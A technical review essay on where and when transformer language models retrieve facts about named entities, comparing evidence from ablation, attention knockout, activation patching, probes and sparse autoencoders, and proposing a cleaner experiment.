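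They measured the importance of each layer at the end of the prompt in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else unchanged. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its value from another prompt and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also harm the later layers that rely on it.

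The later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, the researchers ablated the attention sublayer of layer 18, and the attention sublayer of layer 20 then added more to the right answer than it normally does. Some late MLPs, which usually reduce the logit of the top answer, reduced it less after the ablation.

Suppose, for example, that an attention sublayer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball". When that sublayer is removed, a later attention sublayer adds 0.8 more than before, and the late MLPs subtract 0.6 less. The logit therefore falls by only 0.6 instead of 2. Later layers have made up 70% of the loss, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found for the middle layers of the real model. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't explain this compensation, because the model was trained without it.

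These ablations affected attention at the end of the prompt, so the 70% figure does not apply directly to MLPs at an entity's name. But the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues reported suggest that the processing of the name has backups too. Some of the 69 entity cells that failed the ablation test could have been important, but later layers compensated for their loss. Similarly, Geva and colleagues found that cancelling attention updates at the name had a small effect, which may understate what attention normally contributes there.

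Self-repair is less of a problem for experiments that restore information. In causal tracing or cell injection, any backup components start from a noisy or generic name, so they have little information about the entity. If restoring one state or neuron brings back the right answer, that is good evidence that it can be enough to produce the answer, but not that the model depends on it in a normal run.

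### One location or many

The strongest case for local retrieval claims only that one neuron can determine whose attributes the model will recall, not that it stores everything about the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, activating one neuron at a meaningless "X" often produced a correct answer about a particular entity, while activating the wrong neuron almost never did. If the model needed contributions of similar size from many neurons to recognise an entity such as Obama, activating just one of them should not be enough.

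Evidence from more models supports the distributed reading. In GPT-2 XL, restoring one MLP output had almost no effect. In Pythia 2.8B, five layers built on one another's results, and different facts about Michael Jordan depended on different neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, but the model could still recall them when those layers changed. It is hard to say that a fact is stored in one place if the model can still produce it when the name bypasses that place. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why the best layer for editing a fact often differs from the layer that tracing identifies.

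The two readings may describe different stages of the same process. Because a neuron always writes the same vector, the cell for Obama cannot determine whether the model retrieves his spouse or his birthplace, so later layers have to do that. Yona and colleagues suggest that their cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". On this view, activating a single local cell starts a computation that involves many layers.

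The order of events fits this view, since a key should come before the information it gives access to. Most cells are in the first six layers, and in the two models that Hochman and colleagues tested, the state becomes sufficient at around layer 5 or layer 8 on average.

A key should also matter for every fact about its entity, but the evidence for this is weaker. Yona and colleagues used only two questions per entity. In the experiment on Michael Jordan, which covered nine facts, no neuron in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia mattered for all of them. Jordan's cell could be in layer 0 or 1, which the experiment did not cover, or Pythia may not have one for him.

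The alternative paths are a more serious difficulty. If a cell in layer 2 were the only way to reach the facts about Angela Merkel, the model could not answer correctly when her embeddings skip layer 2 and go straight to layer 4. But Hochman and colleagues found such a route in their example, and the alternative paths in both models skip many layers. At least in these models, any single cell that gives access to an entity's facts would need a backup. Entity cells also performed poorly in these models, and in Llama-3.1-8B, injection worked for only five entities.

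A local key to a distributed computation is therefore a plausible explanation for popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, but little evidence supports it for language models in general. The path search could test this explanation on the 131 entities in Qwen2.5-7B whose cells passed the ablation test. If the paths nearly always include the layer with the entity's cell, the model probably depends on the key. If they often skip that layer and the model still gives the same answer, the cell is only one of several ways for the model to retrieve the same facts.

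## How an attribute reaches the position where the answer is produced

In "The iPhone is made by", information the layers add at "iPhone" can influence the answer only after attention moves it to a later position. "Apple" may therefore become readable at "iPhone" many layers before it affects the answer.

### Blocking attention to the name

Geva and colleagues located this transfer by cutting the links between positions, a method they call attention knockout. They set a link's attention score to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero:

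score(r, c) = −∞ for every head in the layer

Blocking attention from position r to position c in a layer stops r from receiving anything directly from c in that layer. Researchers blocked the final position from attending either to the name or to the other tokens, which express the relation. Each block covered nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J, and they repeated it at every depth.

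Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35–45%, and the reduction was largest in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final position before information about the entity.

Another experiment blocked all but one of the name's tokens in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually persisted if the last token was left visible, but otherwise its probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This supports the common practice of treating the last token as the entity position, at least for the direct route to the answer.

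The size of these effects is less certain than the order in which they occur. Blocking the first token of a prompt harms the prediction whatever that token is, and the first token often belongs to the name. When Geva and colleagues left it visible, the largest loss from blocking the name fell from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20% to less than 5%, but the peaks for the name and the relation still occurred at different layers.

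Information can also reach the final position indirectly. An earlier layer might copy something about the iPhone to "made", and the final position can then get it from there even if its link to "iPhone" is blocked. Blocking that link at several layers at once reduces this problem but does not remove it.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, tested a simpler task with the indirect route blocked. Their prompts told Qwen3-8B, for example, that Einstein was a friend and then asked for the friend's name. They let the final position draw on the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of the model's 36 layers, and stopped the tokens in between from passing it on. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network, but did so for many windows in the second half. The most important layers were a group around layer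 20 and another near the end. The transfer again happened late, but the model only had to copy a word from the prompt, so the result is not evidence about how models recall facts.

The tokens in between still affected the answer. When He and colleagues cut only those tokens' attention to the name, the model often gave a different form of it, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, the final position also attended much less to the name, and the model often gave a wrong answer. Restoring that attention corrected almost all of these failures. The words around a name can therefore affect whether the final position attends to it, even if they do not carry the answer.

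### Attention heads that extract the attribute

To see what the attention heads carry, Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to what each attention sublayer adds at the final position. They counted an extraction event whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. At least one attention sublayer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. At least one MLP sublayer did so at the same position for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

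Blocking attention to the name lowered the extraction rate for attention in GPT-2 XL from 68.2% to 30.2%. When the final position could attend only to itself and the last token of the name, the rate was 44.4%. These two positions account for much of the extraction, but other tokens also contribute.

A head does more than copy. It multiplies the state at the name by learned matrices, whose product W_VO determines what it writes at the final position. Geva and colleagues translated this product into a table of token pairs:

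G = Eᵀ W_VO E

E is the embedding matrix, and each entry of G measures how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to another. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Macintosh", "Mac" and "Apple". For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the right answer was among the ten tokens that some head linked most strongly to one of the name's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

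Some of the knowledge may therefore be in the heads rather than in the state at the name. Even if the state at "iPod" contained only the product's identity, the head in layer 37 could supply "Apple". But this analysis uses the embeddings of single tokens, while in a normal run the heads receive states that many layers have already changed.

Geva and colleagues also gave later attention sublayers the name's states from much earlier layers, which reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Replacing the other tokens' states in the same way had a weaker effect. The heads thus seem to depend on the enrichment of the name's states even when they contain part of the association themselves.

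### Answers as sums of several contributions

In Geva and colleagues' account, the final position first receives the relation and then uses it to select one attribute from the name. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. They measured how much each head adds directly to the logit of each possible answer. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could also measure the contributions from the name and the relation separately.

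They found four types of contribution at the final position:

- Subject heads take attributes from the name, whatever the question. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads promote many possible answers to the question, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the entity.
- Mixed heads draw on both the name and the relation.
- MLP sublayers promote possible answers to the question but do not favour the right one.

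A head counted as a subject head if the name contributed more than ten times as much as the relation to the logit of the right answer, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. An invented example for "The iPhone is made by" shows why the sum works better than its parts:

| Token | Logit added from the name | Logit added from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
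| phone | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| iPad | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Samsung | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The name alone cannot separate "Apple" from "phone", and the relation alone cannot separate "Apple" from "Samsung". Only the total has a clear winner.

This complicates the search for the layer where an attribute emerges. If "phone" ranks highly at the final position in some layer, a subject head may have put it there as a by-product, even though the question was about the maker. Relation heads raise the logits of "Apple" and "Samsung" about equally, so the logit difference between the two, otherwise a good metric, hides their contribution. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work in which the metric compared two names and didn't explain why the model answered with a name at all.

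Their account does not rule out selection by the relation, since the question can still change how strongly a subject head attends to the name. The evidence comes mainly from one model and a small, handwritten set of facts. They counted a fact as known if the right answer was among the top ten tokens. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the entity.

### Recognising the name

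Whether the heads extract anything also depends on whether the model recognises the entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The paper classed a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

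At the last token of the name, one direction was active almost only for known entities, such as the film "12 Angry Men", and another almost only for unknown ones, such as the invented "20 Angry Men". In the 2-billion-parameter model, the directions that best separated the two groups appeared around layer 9.

Ferrando and colleagues found that heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract attributes paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. When they added the direction for unknown entities to the state at a known name, these heads paid less attention to that name. Adding the direction for known entities to the state at an unknown name had the opposite effect. A state can therefore contain an attribute that never reaches the answer because the heads that would extract it attend elsewhere.

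The same directions affected the chat version of the model. Adding the direction for unknown entities made it refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about entities it did not know. Adding the direction for known entities made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player whom it otherwise declined to discuss. In these refusal tests, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the intervention was rather crude. The effects on refusal were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

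### When the relation and the entity take control

Attention blocking shows when the final position needs to receive information, but not when that information can determine the answer. *Relation Before Entity*, a workshop paper by Divyansh Agarwal, tests this by replacing the state at the final position. The receiving prompt is "The capital of France is", and the inserted state comes from one of two others:

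- For relation transfer, it comes from "The official language of France is". The test succeeds if the model answers "French".
- For entity transfer, it comes from "The capital of Japan is". The test succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo".

Agarwal defines the onset as the first tested layer at which the success rate exceeds 0.4 and stays above it at the next tested layer. The second condition excludes isolated spikes. The table gives the results and the gaps at the lowest and highest thresholds tested.

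| Model | Number of layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap (share of depth) | Gap at threshold 0.2 | Gap at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 (43%) | 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 (31%) | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 (44%) | 20 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 (31%) | 14 | 6 |

The relation came first in every model and at every threshold, but the size of the gap varied, mostly because the relation's onset shifted. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 delayed the relation's onset by 8 to 10 layers, but the entity's by no more than two. The relation seems to gain control gradually, whereas the entity takes over quite suddenly.

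In the relation transfer test, both prompts are about France, so the model might answer "French" because the inserted state already contains that word. Agarwal therefore also took the state from "The official language of Japan is". The model should still answer "French" if this state carried only the relation, but "Japanese" if it carried a finished answer. At the best layer for each model, the model gave the answer that fits the donor prompt's relation and the original entity in 79–86% of cases, and the donor prompt's own answer in at most 11%.

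The same kind of prompt pair can test the two signals directly against each other. The inserted relation usually determines the output in the middle layers ("French"), but the donor's whole answer does in late layers ("Japanese"). The changeover happens at layer 18 in both Llama models, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24 in Phi-2, at or close to the entity onset. Random vectors almost never produced either result.

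Agarwal presents this agreement as independent support, but all these experiments replace the same state and share an ambiguity. The state at layer 10 may already contain some information about Japan, but after the patch, later attention heads can still read "France" from the entity position and bring back "Paris". The entity onset is then the layer by which the heads can no longer reverse the patch, and some information about the entity may have arrived earlier. Successful patches in late layers also don't show whether the inserted state contains "Japan" or already contains "Tokyo". In these layers, states from unrelated prompts could also replace the answer, in 92–97% of cases at the peak.

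### The reversal between the two positions

Agarwal also compared patches at the entity position and the final position, using 83 pairs of prompts that shared a relation but named different entities.

| Patched position | Success in early layers | Success in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity position | 90–100% | 2–4% |
| Final position | about 2.4% | 88–97% |

The success rate at the entity position stayed high into the middle layers. It then fell there and rose at the final position, around layers 18–20 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20–22 in Llama-3-8B, 32 in Qwen2.5-3B and 24–26 in Phi-2. Above these layers, replacing "France" with "Japan" at the entity position hardly affects the answer, because the final position already contains the information needed to produce it.

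The paper concludes that the delay is in "routing, not delayed knowledge". Successful patches at the entity position in early layers are weak evidence that knowledge isn't delayed, because patching at the bottom of the network amounts to replacing "France" with "Japan" in the prompt.

Hochman and colleagues' locking experiments are better evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, the state at the name was sufficient for the right answer after fewer than five layers on average. If Llama-3-8B behaves similarly, the name's state can be sufficient about 15 layers before it stops determining the answer, although some of the retrieval may still happen at other positions in the meantime.

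Agarwal's models have roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and every prompt is a short fill-in-the-blank sentence scored on the first word of the answer. The experiments tested only every other layer, so an onset could be one layer earlier than reported. (The paper describes the gaps as 10–16 "tested layers", but these are differences in layer number and span half as many tested layers.)

Only two of the eight prompt families, capitals and official languages, ask about named entities, and those entities are all countries. The other families include plurals, past tenses and chemical symbols. All eight templates put the relation before the entity. The order of the two onsets is probably more general than any of the layer numbers, especially since Geva and colleagues found the same order with a different method and with both word orders.

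### A trait that is readable before it has an effect

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a similar delay for a dialogue partner's expertise, which the model has to infer from a whole conversation and which is not an attribute of a named entity. They had Llama 3.3 70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, and never stated it.

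A linear probe at the position before the model's next turn identified the partner's level best at layer 8 of 80, where it was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By layer 40 it was close to chance. Okamoto and Sarti then took two conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their states to the state of one conversation. They measured the effect with a probe on the last layer, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. The effect was 0.01 when they added the difference at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40.

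Adding the full difference between two states turns one into the other, so this is essentially Agarwal's patch at the final position. The same explanation may also apply, since later attention heads can read the original conversation again and undo an early patch. The early state may therefore be useful even though replacing it has no lasting effect.

The trait's effect on the model's output in this experiment is also doubtful. The last-layer probe has to detect a trait that was barely readable from the midpoint on. Okamoto and Sarti report that late patches changed about a third of the five most probable next tokens, but also that the two output distributions diverged by around 10⁻⁸, which is practically zero. These two results are hard to reconcile. The study is therefore weak support for any particular layer, and it covers only one model.

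### When the model has to look up a second fact

Late transfer is a problem when a model needs one answer to find another. To complete "The founder of the maker of the iPhone is", it has to identify Apple and then Apple's founder. If "Apple" becomes available only in the upper layers, the early MLP sublayers that normally enrich a company's name have already run.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tests this explanation with back-patching. The researchers took a hidden state from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer of the same prompt, so that the layers in between could process it again. They did this separately at the end of the phrase that identifies the intermediate entity ("iPhone" in the example above) and at the final position.

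Back-patching at either position could correct some failures. In the LLaMA models, it worked more often at the final position, which suggests that the second look-up fails more often than the first. In LLaMA 2 13B, the most useful states for the first position came from lower layers, where the model resolves the intermediate entity, while those for the final position came from upper layers, where it works on the second fact. These results fit the idea that the model runs out of layers, although a second pass could also help with problems unrelated to looking up facts.

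Models that answer questions about images face a version of the same problem. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, for example, a model must first recognise the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 such models on questions of this kind, discarding any question for which the model could not identify the picture. Eleven of the 14 still did worse than a text-only model, or than the same model given the name in text, so recognition errors do not explain the gap. LLaVA-MORE-8B answered 23% correctly, compared with 41% for the language model it is built on.

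LLaVA models connect a separately trained image encoder to an existing language model. In the three LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues studied in detail, a probe could identify the pictured entity reliably only from the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had much more training on images, the probe could do so at every layer. Gemma-3-12B recalled facts equally well from images and text, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was only two percentage points worse with images.

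To test whether the LLaVA models were missing the early stage of recall, Venhoff and colleagues ran the underlying language model on the entity's name, saved the outputs of its early MLP sublayers, and inserted them into the image model. They used 100 questions per model that only the language model had answered correctly. Inserting the outputs recovered 35% of these answers on average, compared with 13% for back-patching and 16% for inserting the same kind of outputs at random positions.

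The comparison favours their method, because it chose the position that most increased the probability of the language model's answer, and that answer was always right on these questions. The 35% is still good evidence that early MLP outputs are part of what is missing, but about two thirds of the failures remained. Back-patching did no better than the random baseline, so its successes here provide little evidence that the models simply needed more layers.

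A simpler remedy is to have the model describe the picture in words before it answers. Once it has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through the early layers like any other text. With this kind of prompt, the image model Pixtral-12B improved from 36% to 48%, slightly above its language model's 45% with a similar prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28% to 37%, which halved the gap with its language model, but LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one point. The text-only models also gained between 1 and 6 points, so not all of the improvement comes from passing the name through the early layers.

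## Whether category, company and related products appear in a fixed order

A model might retrieve the attributes of the iPhone in a fixed order, perhaps first that it is a phone, then that Apple makes it, and then that the iPad is a related product. Testing this requires finding the layer where each attribute appears, but different methods give very different layers even for the same kind of fact.

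### Why the methods give different depths

Three results come from closely related Llama models with 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters:

| Property and method | Position | Criterion | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, by locking (Llama 3.1 8B) | Entity | The model still gives the right answer | 4.61 on average | 14% |
| Readable, by linear probe (Llama 3.1 8B) | Entity | The probe reaches its best score | 8 to 32, depending on the kind of entity | 25–100% |
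| Controlling, by patching (Llama 3 8B) | Final | The patch succeeds in more than 40% of cases | 20 | 63% |

The first row comes from Hochman and colleagues, the second from Ravfogel and colleagues and the third from Agarwal. In Agarwal's models, locking occurred at 22% of depth in Qwen3 8B, and the entity took control at 64–89% in the other three. Ravfogel and colleagues summarize the best depth for probes as 50–80%, although their results range more widely.

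These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. Locking finds the first sufficient layer, whereas the probe result is the layer where an attribute is most readable, and the attribute can be nearly as readable many layers earlier. Control at the final position can begin only after attention has moved information about the entity there.

The studies also use different facts. Hochman and colleagues used only facts the model recalled correctly, Ravfogel and colleagues' main dataset includes facts the model may not recall correctly, and Agarwal's named entities are all countries. Subtracting the first row from the second would therefore not show how many more layers an attribute needs to become readable.

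The layer where a probe performs best is a particularly weak basis for ordering attributes. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports that probes identified the speaker best at layer 6, the speaker's sex at layer 8 and dialect region at layer 10. But accuracy was near its peak from about layer 3 to layer 8 for speaker identity, and from layer 8 to layer 10 for dialect region. The paper therefore claims only a coarse order of stages and warns against treating the best layers as "uniquely optimal".

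The alternative is to look for the first layer at which a score passes some threshold, but then the choice of threshold can decide the order. Suppose a probe gives these invented accuracies at the name:

| Layer | Category | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 20% |
| 8 | 66% | 45% |
| 12 | 70% | 74% |
| 16 | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 76% | 86% |

With an accuracy threshold of 40%, the category emerges at layer 4 and the maker at layer 8. At 72%, the maker emerges first, at layer 12, and the category follows at layer 16. At 80%, the category never emerges. Accuracy peaks at layer 20 for both attributes. Saying that the category emerges at layer 4 is therefore incomplete. For others to check the claim, it has to include the method and threshold, as in "A linear probe at the last token of the name recovers the category with at least 40% accuracy from layer 4."

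The text around a word changes the result even with the same probe. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of English words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. They gave the models each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word ...?", or in 50 natural sentences, averaging the models' states across the sentences. Probe scores peaked later and more sharply for words alone. With context, the scores stayed at 80–90% of their peak through large parts of the network. The choice of setup affected the results about as much as the choice of model.

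Because the curves were so flat, Tikhomirova and Wulff also calculated a centre of mass for each property:

centre of mass = Σ (ℓ / L) · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

L is the number of layers, and Δ(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ minus the lowest score at any layer. Each score is the probe's performance minus its performance on shuffled labels. Frequency and similar properties had earlier centres than concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning. When the states came from averaged sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orders was above 0.30, and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type.

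This is good evidence that some kinds of property appear in roughly the same order across models. But frequency is a property of a word, not of the thing it names, and a correlation of 0.30 allows many differences. The study also didn't test named entities, so it can't show whether a product's category appears before its maker.

### Specific nouns before general ones

The most direct causal evidence about levels of generality seems to suggest that models retrieve specific properties before broad ones. In *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) used activation patching to compare nouns at different levels of a hierarchy, such as "food", "beverage" and "tea", in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

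The dataset was built from 1,300 nouns for animals, food and trees, sampled from WordNet, a database of English words and their relationships. The language model Grok-3 arranged the nouns into hierarchies and wrote the prompts. One person then checked the result and corrected less than 4% of the answers. The final dataset has 892 source prompts and 241 concepts in 30 small hierarchies.

Each experiment uses two prompts. The source prompt describes a noun and ends with it, as in "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric". The target prompt asks about a different noun, as in "The color of a cherry is". Almeida and colleagues replaced the state at "cherry" with the state at "turmeric" from the same layer and measured the change in the logit of "yellow":

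Δ(ℓ) = logit after patching layer ℓ − logit without a patch

They then took the five layers with the largest effects and calculated a weighted average of their layer numbers, which they call the centre of gravity:

w(i) = exp Δ(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp Δ(ℓⱼ)

centre of gravity = Σ w(i) · ℓᵢ

The sums run over the five layers. Finally, they averaged the centres of all nouns grouped under the same concept and compared each general concept with the more specific ones directly below it. The table shows how often the more specific concept had the lower centre.

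| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 71% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 73% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50% | 63% | 69% |

Almeida and colleagues summarise this as specific concepts coming first in around 61–78% of cases, but six of the 18 results fall outside that range. The unweighted average is about 66%. They found a significant tendency in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and category with one statistical test and in 14 with the other. When they patched single attention heads instead of whole states, they found it in only 6 with both tests.

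The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. The tree category has only six hierarchies, with an average of 7.5 specific concepts each, which makes 45 comparisons. All comparisons in one hierarchy share the same general concept, so if that concept has a high centre, nearly all of them will support the hypothesis. Six general concepts therefore largely determine the result for trees, which could explain why it ranges from 22% in one model to 89% in another.

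The centre of gravity is also a flawed measure of when something emerges. If the five largest effects were equal and occurred at layers 2, 3, 4, 20 and 21, the centre would be layer 10, which isn't one of the five. Using three, seven or ten layers instead of five mostly preserved the ranking of concepts, with correlations around or above 0.9 except for trees in Llama-2-7B. Using all layers lowered the correlations to between 0.42 and 0.94.

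A more basic problem is that patching a noun, like patching any name, works in the lowest layers before the model has retrieved anything, and stops working once attention has moved the information to later tokens. A low centre might therefore mean that the model finishes processing a specific noun earlier, not that it retrieves the noun's properties earlier. In the turmeric example, attention could also have copied "yellow" from the source prompt, where that word comes before the noun.

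Word frequency may also contribute. For animals and food, Almeida and colleagues compared the order with word counts from a standard corpus and found a significant association in 6 of 12 combinations. In four of those six, the specific nouns that came after their general noun were the more frequent ones.

Even if the order is real, it is between different nouns. For products, the equivalent would be comparing the word "iPhone" with the word "phone". The hypothesis about attributes concerns two facts about the same name, and whether the model retrieves "phone" before "Apple" when it reads "iPhone". The model could process specific nouns early and still retrieve each one's category before its other attributes.

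### Different questions about an entity

Hochman and colleagues compared relations more directly by counting how many layers the name has to pass through for each relation with at least 50 prompts. Broad relations, such as a place's continent, sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters. This fits the idea that specific attributes take more processing.

But Hochman and colleagues describe these examples as anecdotal. The ranking of relations differed between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and between the primary and alternative paths within a model. The comparison also changes several things at once, because "continent" has only a handful of possible answers and concerns places, while "headquarters" has many and concerns organisations. The count measures how many layers a name needs, which is related to depth but not identical to it, because a path can skip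 layers.

The results of the probes that Ravfogel and colleagues ran on the T-REx dataset were also inconsistent. In Llama-3.2-1B, all five relations listed, including genre, citizenship and place of birth, were most readable at three quarters of the model's depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, genre peaked at a quarter of the depth and spoken languages at half, while citizenship and place of birth still peaked at three quarters.

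Citizenship and place of birth are useful to compare because a country is broader than a city. Probe accuracy peaked at the same depth for both attributes in both Llama models, but in Llama-3.1-8B it was 57% for citizenship and only 35% for place of birth. With a threshold of 50%, only citizenship would count as having emerged, so a difference in accuracy could easily be mistaken for a difference in timing. However, the probes seem to sample the network only at every quarter of its depth, so they would miss a gap of a few layers.

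Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, found a clearer order, but for more varied tasks. The first experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers:

| Task | Example | Layers with the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Does an object have a certain property? | "An apple" (is it edible?) | 2–7 |
| How are two things related? | "A leaf and a deer" (would the animal eat the food?) | 8–12 |
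| Is an analogy valid? | "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" | 10–15 |

The property experiment used classifiers trained at each layer, one for each of 20 properties that people had listed for 300 objects. Accuracy rose in the early layers, then fell, and rose slightly again near the end. This suggests that simple properties of common objects become readable early, at 7–25% of the network's depth.

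The later peak for relations doesn't show that models recall related products after categories. In the relation experiments, the text contains both things, and the model has to combine information about them. The hidden state at "deer" can't reflect a relationship with "leaf" until attention has brought information about the leaf there, so a later peak is unsurprising. Recalling the iPad from "iPhone" is a different task because the prompt contains only one of the products.

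The order was also less simple in a larger model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, Bogdan found two peaks for relations and analogies, at layers 12–16 and 25–33, with a clear dip between them. The peaks were most visible in the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. Qwen-2.5-72B also has the double peak, but DeepSeek-V2.5, with 236 billion parameters, does not.

This makes it risky to apply a layer number from a small model to a large one, even as a share of depth. In the 3-billion-parameter model, two-item relations have a single peak at 29–43% of depth. The 70-billion-parameter model has a second peak at 31–41%, which matches the smaller model's well, but its first peak, at 15–20%, has no counterpart there. Bogdan suggests that there may be two parallel hierarchies, or that the model updates its first result with information from the wider context, but calls both explanations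 speculative. The double peak applies to relations and analogies, so it isn't evidence that a large model retrieves a product's maker twice.

Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after the short texts and probed the last word of the filler. The classifiers still recovered information about the first sentence better than chance, but they worked best at deeper layers. The layer where an attribute is easiest to recover can therefore differ between the name and a later position in the same prompt.

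### Factors that can create a false order

None of these studies directly compares the layers at which a product's category, maker and related products emerge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the category of an object and the company behind a product in GPT-J, but they averaged their overall scores over layers. Ravfogel and colleagues' data could be used to test a similar order, since they include the industry and main founder of companies and the production company of films. However, their results by layer combine all the relations for each kind of entity. Geva and colleagues' token lists for the iPod Classic cover the right attributes, but only for that one product and three layers per model.

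A new test would have to deal with several factors that could make one attribute seem to emerge before another.

Some product names include the company or the category. In "Microsoft Excel", attention can copy "Microsoft" to the last token in the first few layers, so the company may appear before the category without any factual recall. The spelling of "iPhone" contains the category, so the category may appear first. This matters in practice, because Ravfogel and colleagues' probes for companies already achieved about two thirds of their best score at the embeddings.

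Frequent answers also have an advantage in the logit lens, and they can inflate a probe's accuracy when the dataset is uneven. If Apple makes 60% of the products in the dataset, a probe that always returns "Apple" is right 60% of the time at every layer.

Questions with few possible answers are easier to guess. One way to correct for this is to subtract the score of a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer:

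adjusted score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Suppose half the products in a dataset are phones and the most common maker accounts for 10% of products. A probe gets the category right for 60% of products and the maker right for 40%. After adjusting for the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, the maker scores higher (0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33) than the category (0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20), despite its lower raw accuracy.

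Answers with several tokens are also hard to score, especially if a test checks only the first token. "Galaxy Tab" and "Galaxy Watch" both begin with "Galaxy", so a model that merely repeats the name "Galaxy" would get credit for knowing a related product. A question can also have several right answers. The iPhone has one maker, but the iPad, the MacBook and AirPods are all related products. If the test accepts only the iPad, the related product will seem to emerge late or not at all.

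A question before the name can favour the attribute it asks about, so comparing the state at "iPhone" in a prompt about the maker and a prompt about the category would compare two different computations.

### A fair test on one set of products

The products should be ones for which the model knows all three attributes, and their names should contain neither the maker nor the category. They should also include pairs that share one attribute but differ in another. The Walkman, the iPod and the PlayStation are a small example:

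| Attribute tested | Names to swap | Shared attribute | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Walkman and PlayStation | Maker (Sony) | player, console |
| Maker | Walkman and iPod | Category (music player) | Sony, Apple |
| Related product | Walkman and PlayStation | Maker (Sony) | Discman, Vita |

Information that Sony makes the product isn't enough for the first pair to succeed, and information that the product plays music isn't enough for the second. The third pair is a weaker test because the category might be enough to tell the Discman from the Vita, so pairs that share both maker and category are also needed. Patching also requires names with the same number of tokens, and a real test would need at least a few hundred products.

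Each question should come in two versions, such as "The Walkman is made by" and "The maker of the Walkman is". The first is better for reading attributes from the name, because the question comes after the name and can't affect the model's state there. The second, together with a control such as "The price of the Walkman is", shows how much a preceding question changes the result.

The experimenter can then measure the three senses of "retrievable" at every layer:

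- Readable: train a separate probe for each attribute on the state at the name and test it on new products.
- Sufficient: lock the state at the name after each layer and find the first layer at which the model still answers each question correctly.
- Controlling: swap the states of the paired products, and find the last layer at which this switches the answer at the name and the first at which it does so at the final position.

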